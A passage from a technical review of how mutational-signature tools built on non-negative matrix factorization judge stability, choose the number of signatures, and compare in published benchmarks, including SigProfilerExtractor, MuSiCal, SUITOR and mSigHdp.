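Frigyesi and Höglund (2008), in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data*, object that the number of components need not equal the number of groups. Two components can define four groups of samples, because a sample can have neither component, only the first, only the second, or both. In 108 acute myeloid leukaemias, they estimated from the quality of fit that the data supported 30 components, while the cophenetic coefficient indicated five groups. Five may be a good estimate of the number of subtypes, but it is a poor guide to how many components NMF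 can find.

They still used the coefficient to choose the number of groups, but they weighted each run's connectivity matrix by its fit, from 1 for the run with the lowest error to 0 for the run with the highest. A poor local minimum therefore counts less than a good solution.

Runs can also agree on groups when the data contain none. Suppose the proportion of signature A in a study's tumours is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the tumours form no subtypes. Every run that finds the same two signatures will divide the tumours at 50%, and the consensus matrix will show two perfect blocks. Ordinary clustering has the same weakness. When it is used to divide points scattered evenly over a square into four groups, it tends to separate the same four corners each time.

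A high coefficient therefore means little unless we know what value structureless data would give. Frigyesi and Höglund point out that the coefficient varies with the number of groups even for random data. In *M3C* (2020), John, Watson and colleagues make a related criticism of consensus clustering, from which Brunet's check descends. They found that its usual rule for choosing the number of groups was biased towards high numbers and often produced groups that did not exist. They correct for this by comparing the result with reference data that have no clusters.

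The cophenetic coefficient usually has the opposite bias, because it tends to fall as groups are added. *Comprehensive Cross-Population Analysis of High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer* (2016) re-examined a cancer for which earlier studies had reported four subtypes. The coefficient was highest for two groups in each population, and four groups did not represent the data better than two or three in any data set. This undermines the claim of four subtypes, but it is weaker evidence for two, because the coefficient would probably be higher for a small number of groups anyway.

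### Agreement about components

For mutational signatures, comparing the components directly makes more sense. Their order varies from run to run, so they have to be matched first. Pairing each signature with the most similar one in another run does not always work, because two signatures may have the same best match.

Suppose one run returns signatures P₁ and Q₁ and another returns P₂ and Q₂, with these cosine similarities:

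| | P₂ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Q₁ | 0.93 | 0.60 |

P₁ and Q₁ are both most similar to P₂. If P₁ is paired with P₂, Q₁ has to be paired with Q₂, and the total similarity is 1.55. Pairing P₁ with Q₂ and Q₁ with P₂ gives 1.83. Ten signatures can be paired in more than three million ways, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying them all.

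SigProfilerExtractor, the program by Islam and colleagues, builds its consensus signatures on this algorithm. By default it runs NMF 100 times at every rank from 1 to 25, with new random starting values each time. Before each run it also replaces every count in the table with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the observed count, so a count of 100 typically becomes a number between 90 and 110. This resampling is meant to find signatures that do not depend on the chance fluctuations in one table.

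Next, the program scales down tumours with extremely high mutation counts, which could otherwise dominate the fit. It calculates a cutoff from the data, but never sets it below 9,600 mutations for the usual 96 mutation types. Islam and colleagues found that leaving out this step made results on simulated data significantly worse.

At rank k, the 100 runs produce 100k signatures, which the program sorts into k clusters:

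1. It picks k random starting points as cluster centres.
2. It takes the runs one at a time and uses the Hungarian algorithm to match each run's signatures to the centres, so that every cluster receives exactly one signature from each run.
3. It moves each centre to the average of its cluster.
4. It repeats the matching and averaging until the clusters stop improving.

The final averages, or centroids, are the consensus signatures.

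The program scores each cluster by its silhouette. For one signature in a cluster, let a be its average distance from the other signatures in that cluster and b its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the average over the cluster is the stability of the consensus signature. With 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance, a signature with a = 0.02 and b = 0.40 has a silhouette of 0.95.

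A signature's silhouette depends on how similar it is to other signatures as well as on how well it reproduces. If a is still 0.02 but a similar signature in the solution reduces b to 0.05, the silhouette drops to 0.60. A less reproducible signature, with a = 0.10, scores 0.83 if it has no close neighbours and b is 0.60. Flat signatures tend to resemble one another, so they can get low scores even when they reproduce almost exactly.

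The silhouette also depends on the choice of distance. Some analyses use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between vectors scaled to length 1, which is √(2(1 − cosine similarity)). Cosine distances of 0.02 and 0.40 then become about 0.20 and 0.89, and the silhouette falls from 0.95 to 0.78, although the components are the same. A threshold chosen for one distance is therefore not valid for the other.

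### The 0.80 and 0.20 thresholds

SigProfilerExtractor classifies a whole-genome solution as stable if its signatures have an average stability of at least 0.80 and none is below 0.20. For exomes, Islam and colleagues recommend thresholds of 0.70 and 0.10. Exomes contain far fewer mutations, so Poisson resampling changes their mutation counts proportionally more. The program then compares the stable solutions, balancing the number of signatures against the quality of fit.

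The program's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, also lists a default minimum of 1.0 for the sum of the average and the lowest stability. This minimum matters only if the user relaxes one of the other two tests, because any solution that passes both at their default settings has a sum of at least 1.0.

These thresholds apply to whole solutions, so a solution can pass even if one of its signatures is quite unstable. For example, if nine signatures have a stability of 0.90 and a tenth has 0.20, the average is 0.83 and all ten pass. Deciding whether to trust one signature requires that signature's own silhouette, which the program reports.

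Signatures can differ a lot between runs even when the average silhouette reaches 0.80. In the two-signature example, suppose 50 runs return the wide pair and 50 return the tight pair, the two extremes of what fits the data. With cosine distance, both clusters have an average silhouette of about 0.85, so the solution passes. Its first consensus signature is (0.575, 0.3, 0.125), which is close to the true signature, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), only because the true signature lies near the middle of the possible range. If most runs had returned the tight pair, the silhouette would have stayed high while the consensus signature moved away from the true one.

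Islam and colleagues give two possible reasons for low stability. The Poisson resampling may have led to different solutions, or NMF may have several points at which it can stop. Both may act together, and the stability score can't be used to tell them apart.

Islam and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 simulated genomes containing 30 signatures, and repeated the simulation 20 times at each noise level. The program extracted an average of 23.45 signatures without noise and 21.60 with 10% noise. More than 99% of these were correct at both levels, so it missed over a fifth of the signatures but reported very few false ones. Because the test covers the whole program, including its choice of rank and its fitting method, it doesn't show how much the stability thresholds contribute to this result.

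### Discarding poor runs and unusual components

A consensus can be misleading if some of its runs fit the data poorly. Degasperi, Amarante and colleagues (2020), in *A practical framework and online tool for mutational signature analyses*, tested whether discarding such runs helps. They simulated five data sets, each with 30 tumours generated from ten COSMIC signatures. Each tumour had between 1,000 and 50,000 mutations from five of these signatures, chosen at random, plus Poisson noise. They kept the number of tumours small because many real studies have only tens.

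For each data set, they ran NMF 1,000 times in each of two ways. With filtering, they made 20 resampled tables and ran NMF from 50 random starts on each. They kept at most ten runs per table, and only those with an error within 0.1% of the lowest on that table. Without filtering, they made 1,000 resampled tables and ran NMF once on each. They also compared three versions of NMF and three ways of clustering the resulting signatures.

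Only the combination of filtering and the Kullback-Leibler divergence recovered all ten signatures with cosine similarities reliably above 0.9. Identifying ten as the correct number from a clear drop in the average silhouette also required a clustering method that never puts two signatures from the same run in one cluster. Standard hierarchical clustering and a method based on typical cluster members, which both lack this restriction, did not give a clear answer.

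Restricting the matching to one-to-one probably helps reveal an excessive rank. When the rank is too high, the extra component tends to differ between runs. An unrestricted method can put it in whichever cluster it resembles, and the clusters may still look compact. One-to-one matching forces the extra components into one cluster even if they have little in common, which lowers that cluster's silhouette.

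Degasperi and colleagues' comparison does not completely isolate the effect of filtering, because the filtered analysis used 20 resampled tables and the unfiltered one used 1,000. But the result makes sense, since filtering removes poor local minima. Filtering cannot remove disagreement between equally good solutions. When they plotted the signatures from many runs, some, including COSMIC signatures 3, 5 and 8, formed rings instead of compact clusters. They suggest that these rings reflect multiple solutions to the NMF problem, and that this is a property of particular signatures.

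If the signatures in a cluster form a ring, their average may lie in the middle, where no run produced a signature. Degasperi and colleagues instead report the medoid, the member of the cluster that is closest on average to the others, so each reported signature comes from an actual run. However, the medoids of different clusters may come from different runs, so they do not necessarily fit the data well together.

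A filter can also discard unusual components, regardless of the error of the run that produced them. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019) do this in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* with consensus NMF, a method for analysing gene activity in single cells. Its components are sets of genes that cells switch on together. Some characterise one type of cell, and others belong to an activity that many types share, such as cell division.

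Across 200 runs of NMF on the same simulated cells, the components varied substantially. Runs often split one true gene program into several components or merged several programs into one. Consensus NMF tries to remove these mistakes by pooling the components from all runs and measuring each one's average distance from its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is 30% of the number of runs, or 60 for 200 runs. The method discards any component whose average distance exceeds a threshold. It then sorts the rest into k clusters with the k-means algorithm, takes the median of each cluster, and refits the cells using those medians.

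Roughly speaking, a component is kept only if it appears in at least 30% of the runs. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Kotliar and colleagues say they originally used 35% for the simulations and 30% for the real data, and that using 30% throughout did not change the results. The filter removes rare mistakes, but it keeps a mistake that most runs make and would remove a real program that most runs miss.

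The distance threshold is harder to set. Kotliar and colleagues chose it separately for each data set by cutting off the long tail in a histogram of distances. Their thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between components of length 1. A distance of 0.10 corresponds to a cosine of 0.995, so they kept only components with very close neighbours. Among later studies, *ORAI1 mutation with mixed loss- and gain-of-function properties causes immunodeficiency and HLH* (2025) used 0.05 for immune cells, while *Single-cell lineage tracing in tumor organoids identifies expansion states* (2026) used 0.5 for lung cancer, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.875. The best threshold may vary between data sets, but "consensus" does not mean the same degree of agreement in each paper.

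Discarding unusual components also automatically makes the remaining ones agree better, so a silhouette calculated after this filter partly measures how strict the filter was. The error filter is less circular, because it selects runs by how well they fit the data, regardless of whether their components resemble those from other runs.

There is some evidence that the consensus improves accuracy as well as agreement. Kotliar and colleagues simulated 15,000 cells of 13 types, with 20 versions at each of three noise levels. Some cells also had one activity program. Consensus NMF separated the true programs more often than single NMF runs did. When they allowed 5% of the reported genes to be wrong, consensus NMF found 61% of the genes in the activity program. Sorting cells into separate groups found 56%, even though it used the true cell types and activity levels, which no real analysis would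 know. Assigning each cell to a single group therefore lost a modest amount of information.

### New starting values and new data

Brunet's consensus matrices and consensus NMF both vary only the random start, so they test whether NMF reaches the same answer each time on one fixed table. They can't show whether the answer would change if the noise in the data were different. Kotliar and colleagues avoid resampling because they normalise their data before running NMF, so the table no longer contains counts.

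Signature researchers have resampled their data from early on. The 2013 method by Alexandrov and colleagues first removes the rarest mutation types, which together make up at most 1% of all mutations. Then, before each run, it redraws every tumour's mutations at random, using the observed proportions of the mutation types as probabilities. Each tumour keeps its total number of mutations, whereas Poisson resampling lets the total vary a little. *MutSignatures* (2020), which describes a later program based on the same procedure, calls resampling crucial for finding reliable signatures and says that other programs leave it out.

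Both kinds of resampling reproduce chance errors in the observed table. If a tumour has no mutations of some type, every resampled version has none either, even if the true process occasionally produces them. The 100 resampled tables vary around the observed one, so if chance made some mutation type too common there, it will also be too common on average in the resampled tables, and averaging the runs will not correct it.

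SigProfilerExtractor changes both the starting values and the table between runs, so either could cause a difference between two runs. Degasperi and colleagues' design, with 50 starts on each of 20 tables, can separate the two. Differences between good runs on the same table must come from the starting values, and any further differences between tables come from the noise. They used the design to filter runs and did not report the two effects separately, but doing so would require no more computing. Reporting them separately would also help with the problem Laursen and Hobolth found, that the apparent sensitivity of signatures to noise depended on whether each table got new starting values.

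Another test keeps the starting values fixed and changes the data. Brunet and colleagues ran NMF on the leukaemia samples at rank 2 from one set of random starting values, varying the number of genes from 1,000 to 6,913. Across this range, NMF separated the myeloid from the lymphoblastic samples with few errors, while hierarchical clustering did so only with one of two linkage rules and between 1,800 and 3,200 genes.

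Resampling cannot show what would happen with different patients, because each resampled table contains the same tumours. If two processes occur together in all of them, every run may return the same mixture. Degasperi and colleagues therefore extracted signatures separately from two large collections, 3,107 primary tumours from 21 organs and 3,096 metastatic tumours from 15. For 14 of the 15 organs in both collections, the metastatic signatures were most similar to the primary signatures from the same organ. The match was stronger than chance at the 0.01 level in eight organs. The pattern mostly persisted when they extracted one or two more or fewer signatures from the metastatic tumours.

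The pancreas was the exception, with 313 primary tumours but only 75 metastatic ones, and 15 signatures to find. The comparison counted two signatures as matching if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.85, a threshold well below what researchers usually expect of repeated runs on the same tumours. The comparison is good evidence that signatures from an organ resemble one another across patients, but not that each signature's 96 values are accurate.

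## Choosing the number of signatures

Fit alone can't determine the number of signatures (the rank), because adding a signature never makes the best possible fit worse. NMF can keep the old solution by setting the new signature's exposure to zero in every tumour, and it can usually improve the fit slightly by using the new signature to match noise. At rank 96, it can reproduce any table of 96 mutation types exactly with signatures that explain nothing, by giving each type its own signature.

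If the rank is too low, NMF merges processes. At rank 1, minimising the divergence always returns the pooled profile of all the mutations, however many processes caused them. If the rank is too high, NMF splits one process into several signatures or fits the extra signatures to noise, which can send researchers looking for causes that do not exist. *SUITOR* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports splitting in simulated tumours with nine true signatures, where the program signeR sometimes returned two versions of the same signature.

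### The elbow and the cophenetic coefficient

The simplest rule is to plot the error against the rank and look for an "elbow", after which the error falls only slowly. If the error is 100, 60, 40, 32, 27 and 24 at ranks 1 to 6, one analyst might put the elbow at rank 3 and another at rank 4. The rule also tends to miss rare signatures, because a signature that accounts for a small share of all mutations hardly changes the total error.

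The program sigfit looks for the elbow automatically. When Islam and colleagues tested it on simulated tumours with 11 or more signatures, it did worse when it selected the number of signatures than when they gave it the true number.

Brunet and colleagues' rule is based on the fall in the cophenetic coefficient and doesn't take into account how well the components fit. It also has the coefficient's problems described earlier, including its tendency to favour small numbers of groups.

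### Penalties for extra signatures

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) balances fit against the number of parameters:

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

L is the likelihood of the best fit, p is the number of parameters and N is the number of observations. The chosen rank is the one with the lowest BIC. EMu, signeR and TensorSignatures, three of the programs that Islam and colleagues tested, use this criterion.

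Each extra signature adds 95 free probabilities (the 96th follows, because they sum to 1) and one exposure per tumour, which makes 1,095 parameters for 1,000 tumours. BIC's penalty also depends on the number of observations, and it isn't obvious what counts as one. For BIC to favour an extra signature, the log-likelihood has to rise by about 3,780 if each tumour is an observation, or by about 6,280 if each cell of the table is. Lee and colleagues object more fundamentally that BIC suits models with a fixed number of parameters, whereas in NMF the number grows with the data because every new tumour brings new exposures.

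BIC also depends on the noise model behind the likelihood, which is usually Poisson. Real mutation counts tend to vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The negative binomial distribution can describe this extra variation because it gives a count with mean μ a variance of μ + μ²/d instead of μ, so a smaller d means more variation. In *mSigHdp*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used this distribution to simulate tumours. They chose d = 30 for single-base mutations because known signatures then reconstructed the simulated tumours about as accurately as they reconstruct real ones.

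With d = 30, a count with mean 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 185, compared with 32 for a Poisson count, so its variance is about 34 times as large. An extra signature that matches some of this variation greatly raises the Poisson likelihood, but the BIC penalty for adding it is the same as it would be for Poisson counts. BIC can therefore select too many signatures.

Fitting NMF with a negative binomial likelihood greatly reduces how much an extra signature can improve the fit by describing noise. But the likelihood's parameter d must also be estimated, and it may differ between tumours. If the estimate is too low, the model will treat a weak but real signature as noise.

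Automatic relevance determination (ARD) starts with more components than it should need and removes the surplus during the fit. The fit estimates each component along with a weight that controls the typical size of its entries. The weights of components that contribute little shrink towards zero, and the number of components that remain is the rank. In effect, ARD searches for the most probable factorisation under a prior that favours few, sparse components. Lee and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to the settings of this prior and to the tolerance, both set in advance.

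SignatureAnalyzer, a widely used program, relies on automatic relevance determination (ARD). Lee and colleagues ran it on simulated tumours with only one true signature, and it reported a false second signature in 17 of 20 data sets. SUITOR, SigProfilerExtractor and signeR reported no false signatures.

Islam and colleagues found a much larger failure in the simulations with 30 signatures mentioned earlier. Without noise, SignatureAnalyzer chose 26 signatures on average, of which between four and five were false. When noise affected about 10% of the mutations, it chose 96, of which about 91 were false. There are 96 mutation types, so 96 signatures are enough to fit any table perfectly.

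SignatureAnalyzer's false signatures also became sharper as the noise increased. Islam and colleagues measured this with the Shannon equitability index, which is 1 for a perfectly flat signature and 0 for one with a single mutation type. The average for the false signatures fell from 0.83 without noise to 0.34 with 10% noise, which is in the range of the sparsest COSMIC signatures. Over-fitting can therefore also produce signatures with a few sharp peaks, which can look like the mark of a specific process.

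Islam and colleagues conclude that both ARD and BIC are vulnerable to noise. Their evidence is strong for ARD but weaker for BIC. SigneR, which uses BIC, also reported more false signatures as noise increased, about 21 instead of six. But it performed about as badly when they gave it the true number of signatures, so they attribute its decline mainly to its factorisation method.

### Held-out counts

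Cross-validation hides some of the data, fits the model to the rest and measures how well it predicts the hidden part. Adding signatures should reduce the prediction error while the new ones describe real processes, then increase it once they describe noise.

Lee and colleagues' program, SUITOR, hides about a tenth of each tumour's mutation types in each of ten rounds, so it hides every count once. In the first round, it might hide types 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91 in one tumour, and types 2, 12, 22 and so on in the next. Hiding whole tumours doesn't work for NMF, because the fit would have no exposures for them, and estimating those exposures would require the hidden counts.

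Standard NMF can't fit a table with missing entries, so SUITOR fills them with initial guesses, updates W and H, replaces the guesses with the counts that the new W and H predict, and repeats until the fit converges. It does this from 300 random starts and keeps the solution with the highest likelihood. For each rank, it then adds up the prediction errors from all ten rounds, and it chooses the rank with the lowest total.

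Lee and colleagues tested SUITOR on data from an experiment in which other researchers had exposed human stem cells to known mutagens, so the true signatures were available. With a match defined as a cosine similarity above 0.8, SUITOR found ten of the 11 signatures, SignatureAnalyzer nine, signeR six and SigProfilerExtractor five. With a threshold of 0.9, SUITOR and SignatureAnalyzer found seven each, and the other two counts did not change. SignatureAnalyzer had an advantage in this experiment because each sample was exposed to only one mutagen, and the method's prior favours few signatures per sample.

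Rare signatures were harder to find. In the simulations with nine signatures, SUITOR found SBS8 in 12 of 20 data sets and SBS41 in 17. SignatureAnalyzer found them in 14 and 19, and SigProfilerExtractor in 6 and 7. None of the programs found SBS40, a flat signature that was present in only one tumour.

SUITOR also had the lowest prediction errors on real tumours from eight types of cancer. This is weaker evidence, because SUITOR chooses the rank by minimising prediction error and the other programs do not. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the other programs also can't handle missing counts.

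Good prediction does not guarantee correct signatures. If two processes always occur in the same proportions, one merged signature predicts the hidden counts as well as two separate ones. A sequencing error that recurs in many tumours is also predictable, so cross-validation may favour adding a signature for it. Tumours with extreme mutation counts can cause under-fitting. When Lee and colleagues included 17 such tumours in a set of 60 colorectal cancers, SUITOR detected only two signatures, SBS6 and SBS10a.

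The details of the method also matter. The program SparseSignatures uses held-out counts to choose both the rank and the strength of a penalty that makes signatures sparser. Lee and colleagues tested it on 20 simulated data sets with eight signatures each, and it reported more than 12 in nine of them. On real tumours it tended to find slightly fewer signatures than the other programs, and its signatures were spikier and less like those in COSMIC. A third cross-validation program, CV2K, found all eight signatures in 19 of the 20 simulated data sets. After Lee and colleagues added false mutations to imitate sequencing errors, it found eight in only six data sets and seven in the rest.

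### The hierarchical Dirichlet process

A hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP) estimates the number of signatures along with the signatures themselves. It assigns each mutation to an existing cluster or a new one, and each cluster contains the mutations produced by one signature.

In the simplest, non-hierarchical version, after n mutations the next one starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + n), where α is the concentration parameter. Before the mutation types are taken into account, the expected number of clusters among 1,000 mutations is about 7.5 if α is 1, but only about 1.4 if α is 0.05. The hierarchical version links the tumours so that they can share signatures. The analyst sets a prior on α, which makes new signatures more or less likely, but does not set the rank.

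Liu and colleagues' program, mSigHdp, repeatedly reassigns mutations to clusters at random, with probabilities that depend on the model and the data. This produces many plausible clusterings, and the program groups similar clusters from them into signatures. By default, a signature counts as well supported if it appears in at least 90% of the clusterings. This resembles a stability check, but the variation comes from uncertainty in the model rather than from new random starts for NMF.

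Settings and processing steps strongly affect the result. On one set of simulated tumours, 45% of the signatures from an earlier HDP program were correct. A prior that favoured smaller values of α raised this to 54%. mSigHdp, which groups the clusters differently, reached 78%, and 99% when Liu and colleagues also reduced the mutation counts of highly mutated tumours. Some of its remaining false signatures consisted almost entirely of one mutation type, so Liu and colleagues advise scepticism about such signatures.

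### Combining stability and fit

SigProfilerExtractor uses stability to rule out ranks and then uses fit to choose among the rest. For whole genomes, it works as follows:

1. It keeps only the solutions that pass the stability thresholds described earlier.
2. It takes the stable solution with the most signatures as a reference and calculates its reconstruction error for every tumour.
3. It goes down through the smaller stable solutions and compares their errors with the reference's, using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. This tests whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another.
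4. It stops when the p-value falls below 0.05, meaning that the smaller solution fits significantly worse.
5. It chooses the smallest solution that did not fit significantly worse. If there is none, it chooses the reference.

Suppose the solutions with 4, 5, 7 and 8 signatures are stable. The program compares the 8-signature solution with each of the other three. If the p-values are 0.70 for 7 signatures, 0.20 for 5 and 0.01 for 4, it chooses 5. For exomes, it skips the comparison and chooses the stable solution with the most signatures, because Islam and colleagues wanted more sensitivity when mutations are scarce.

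The test makes the program conservative, because two solutions can differ in fit without the difference being significant. This matters most for rare signatures. Suppose that, in a study of 1,000 tumours, leaving out one signature raises the errors of only 20 tumours, from typical to the highest of all. The p-value would still be about 0.44, so the program would accept the smaller solution. For the difference to be significant, the omission would have to affect about 5% of the tumours, or about 11% in a study of 200.

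The test has so little power here because it treats the two sets of errors as independent, although both come from the same tumours. A paired test would compare the two errors for each tumour and could detect smaller changes, though it might also pick up trivial ones.

MuSiCal, the program by Jin and colleagues, uses stability differently from SigProfilerExtractor, which sorts the signatures from runs at rank k into exactly k clusters. Jin and colleagues consider this artificial because runs at the wrong rank may not contain k distinct signatures. MuSiCal therefore chooses the number of clusters separately, using the gap statistic, which compares how compact the clusters are with the compactness expected in data without clusters.

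At the correct rank, repeated runs should return the same signatures, so the number of clusters should equal the rank. If the rank is 10 but two signatures are versions of the same process, the gap statistic may identify only nine clusters. MuSiCal chooses the largest rank that equals the number of clusters.

The numbers can also match by accident when the rank is too high, so MuSiCal requires an average silhouette of at least 0.7 and a minimum of at least 0.2. These thresholds are parameters, although Jin and colleagues call the method parameter-free. The method cannot rule out a merged signature that every run reproduces.

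### What the benchmarks found

Islam and colleagues compared SigProfilerExtractor with 13 other tools in 34 simulated scenarios, 32 of them without noise. Precision is the share of extracted signatures that match a true one, and sensitivity is the share of true signatures found. The F₁ score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

With five or fewer signatures, most tools scored above 0.90. With 11 to 21 signatures, only SigProfilerExtractor, its predecessor SigProfiler_PCAWG and SignatureAnalyzer did. With 25 or more, SigProfilerExtractor scored about 0.90 and every other tool scored below 0.80. Many developers had tested their tools only on simulations with five or fewer signatures, so they would not have seen this drop in scores. Islam and colleagues estimate that about 60% of cancer types are as complex as their hardest scenarios.

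Where possible, the tools were also run with the true number of signatures. SigProfilerExtractor's score hardly changed, so its rule for choosing the rank had little effect on its accuracy in these simulations. MutSpec, another NMF tool, also scored about the same either way, but lower than SigProfilerExtractor, so its main weakness was probably its factorisation method rather than its choice of rank.

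In the simulations with 30 signatures, noise made SigProfilerExtractor miss a few more signatures but report hardly any false ones. Across all 20 data sets with 10% noise, it reported three false signatures, compared with 417 for signeR and 1,819 for SignatureAnalyzer.

In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, MuSiCal performed slightly better overall than SigProfilerExtractor. The benchmark used ten simulated data sets for each of 25 tumour types. MuSiCal had a higher average area under the precision-recall curve in 18 tumour types, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of them. The two programs performed similarly in the remaining seven tumour types.

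The tools could differ much more in the number of signatures they chose than in their scores. In the melanoma example, SigProfilerExtractor scored 0.84 with only three signatures, and MuSiCal scored 0.92 with nine. The scores were close because Jin and colleagues first broke each extracted signature down into COSMIC signatures and then checked whether those were the true ones. A merged signature can therefore earn credit for all its parts. This makes sense when the parts are already in the catalogue, but in a search for new signatures, researchers might see only the merged one. Islam and colleagues' scoring is stricter, since a merged signature usually counts as false and its parts as missed.

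The simulated data also differed. Islam and colleagues used randomly generated signatures and exposures in their noise test, so signatures were probably less likely to merge than in Jin and colleagues' more realistic data.

In each of the four benchmarks below, the best program belonged to the team that ran the test.

| Benchmark | Best program | SigProfilerExtractor's result |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | SigProfilerExtractor | F₁ of about 0.90 with 25 or more signatures |
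| Jin and colleagues | MuSiCal | Area of 0.893, against 0.929 |
| Lee and colleagues | SUITOR | 5 of 11 mutagen signatures, against 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | mSigHdp | 69% and 39% of true signatures in two data sets, against 89% and 78% |

This can happen without cheating, because developers know best how to set up their own program and naturally test it on the problems they designed it to solve. But the tests may still be biased. For example, Liu and colleagues chose the prior for their analysis of insertions and deletions by trying several values on the simulated data they also used for the benchmark. The teams also overlap, since Yang Wu and Steven Rozen co-wrote both the SigProfilerExtractor and mSigHdp papers.

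A test by researchers with no program of their own would be better evidence. Without one, the most useful results are those for programs that a team did not build, especially where several teams agree. Three teams (Islam et al., Lee et al. and Liu et al.) found that SignatureAnalyzer reported many false signatures in at least some simulations. In Liu et al.'s two sets of single-base mutations, only 29% and 19% of the signatures it reported were correct. SignatureAnalyzer did much better when Liu et al. reduced or removed the noise, and they say that an earlier assessment on noise-free data did not predict its performance on realistic data.

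By contrast, at least 90% of the signatures SigProfilerExtractor reported in Liu and colleagues' two sets were correct, but it missed many, especially rare ones. This fits Lee and colleagues' results for SBS8 and SBS41, and Islam and colleagues' own finding that it detected fewer than 24 of 30 signatures even without noise. The signatures it reports are therefore more reliable than its estimate of how many signatures there are.

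A higher rank recovers only some of the missing signatures. When Liu and colleagues added two signatures to the number that SigProfilerExtractor had selected, it found an average of 1.2 more true signatures and 0.8 more false ones. When they set the number to 21, as mSigHdp had selected, it found 2.2 more true signatures and 1.8 more false ones. For insertions and deletions, raising the rank added only false signatures. Jin and colleagues found that SigProfilerExtractor improved with the rank that MuSiCal had selected, but still did worse than MuSiCal. The factorisation itself therefore accounts for some of the missing signatures.

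### How researchers choose in practice

Different programs can give different numbers of signatures for the same real data. Calvet, Blanco Martinez-Illescas and colleagues (2025), in *Sex and smoking bias in the selection of somatic mutations*, analysed mutations in 79 samples of normal bladder tissue. An HDP program extracted five signatures, plus a "null" one, while SigProfilerExtractor extracted three. Those three resembled the three most active HDP signatures, which Calvet and colleagues interpreted. The comparison gives little evidence about whether the other two HDP signatures are real but weak or the result of over-fitting.

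Researchers also override the automatic rules. Martínez-Jiménez, Movasati and colleagues (2023), in *Pan-cancer whole-genome comparison of primary and metastatic solid tumours*, used SigProfilerExtractor on 21 tissue groups but chose the ranks by looking at its plots of stability and fit. For each group, they chose separate ranks for single-base changes, double-base changes, and small insertions and deletions, making 63 choices in all. This produced 440 signatures. Raising every rank by one, or lowering every rank by one, would have changed the total by 63, or 14%. They later matched or grouped similar signatures, which removes some duplicates but cannot restore a signature that a low rank has merged into another.

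In *Genomic landscape of adult testicular germ cell tumours*, Ní Leathlobhair, Frangou and colleagues (2024) replaced the program's rule with their own. They chose the solution that best reconstructed the tumours while keeping the average stability above 0.9. This threshold is stricter than the default of 0.80, but because fit usually improves with rank, their rule tends to choose the largest rank that passes. The default rule looks for the smallest rank whose fit is not significantly worse. The two rules could therefore choose different ranks from the same runs.

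With an HDP, researchers exercise judgement when they choose the settings. *Somatic evolution following cancer treatment in normal tissue* used ten known signatures as priors for single-base mutations, nine from COSMIC and one linked to the drug temozolomide, and started with 25 clusters. Using prior knowledge is reasonable when the patients' treatments are known, but it makes the result less independent of the catalogue.

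The COSMIC catalogue itself depends on how researchers chose the number of signatures. According to Islam and colleagues, the PCAWG analysis that led to the catalogue's third version used two tools, SigProfiler_PCAWG and SignatureAnalyzer. SigProfiler_PCAWG required someone to choose the number manually, while SignatureAnalyzer used automatic relevance determination (ARD). Lee and colleagues note that the PCAWG researchers attributed most mismatches between extracted and known signatures to the difficulty of choosing the right number.

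New tumours can help settle such disagreements. On 194 breast cancers from PCAWG, SigProfilerExtractor found eight signatures, SUITOR and signeR found nine each, and SignatureAnalyzer found 12. Lee and colleagues then ran each program on 440 breast cancers from another study and checked which signatures reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Seven of SigProfilerExtractor's eight signatures reappeared, as did eight of SUITOR's nine, eight of signeR's nine and eight of SignatureAnalyzer's 12. Some of the four that SignatureAnalyzer did not find again may still be real, because SBS5, a flat signature found in many cancers, failed the same test with every program.

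## Stable factorisations that recover the wrong signatures

The two-signature example showed that repeated runs can agree on the wrong signatures. Pancotti, Rollo and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis*, found that this also happens with signatures from the COSMIC catalogue. They ran SigProfilerExtractor on tumours simulated from known signatures, so they could check every answer. For each setting they generated ten data sets with 5,000 mutations per tumour, about the median in PCAWG. They kept the program's defaults, except that they used 30 NMF runs at each rank instead of 100.

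They started with two groups of similar signatures. One had six flat signatures, including SBS3 and SBS5, and the other had five much less flat ones, including SBS18 and SBS36. Each group was easy to recover by itself. With 200 tumours, the program recovered every signature in nine of the ten data sets, and with 500 tumours, in all ten.

Mixing the two groups made the problem much harder. The table shows the results for all 11 signatures together, and the last three columns give medians over the ten data sets.

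| Tumours | Data sets with all 11 signatures recovered | Average stability | Lowest stability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 124 |
| 500 | 0 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 129 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 41 |
| 5,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 36 |

Someone judging these analyses by stability would trust those with 200 or 500 tumours, which were always wrong, over those with 10,000, which were usually right.

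With few tumours, the program cannot separate similar signatures, so it returns a few components that merge them. Pancotti and colleagues report that it began to separate the signatures within each group only at 3,000 tumours, and still did so poorly at 5,000. Merged components are easy to reproduce because they don't depend on how a run would have divided the signatures. They also tend to be far apart, which raises their silhouettes. SBS18 and SBS36 have a cosine similarity of 0.91, so if a program separates them correctly, their clusters are only about 0.09 apart. If the signatures within each cluster differ by only 0.02, the silhouette is about 0.78, whereas two merged components 0.5 apart would score 0.96 with the same spread.

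The average probably stops falling at 0.81 because of the program's 0.80 threshold. The program chooses the solution partly for its stability, so the reported average can't go below the threshold unless no solution passes.

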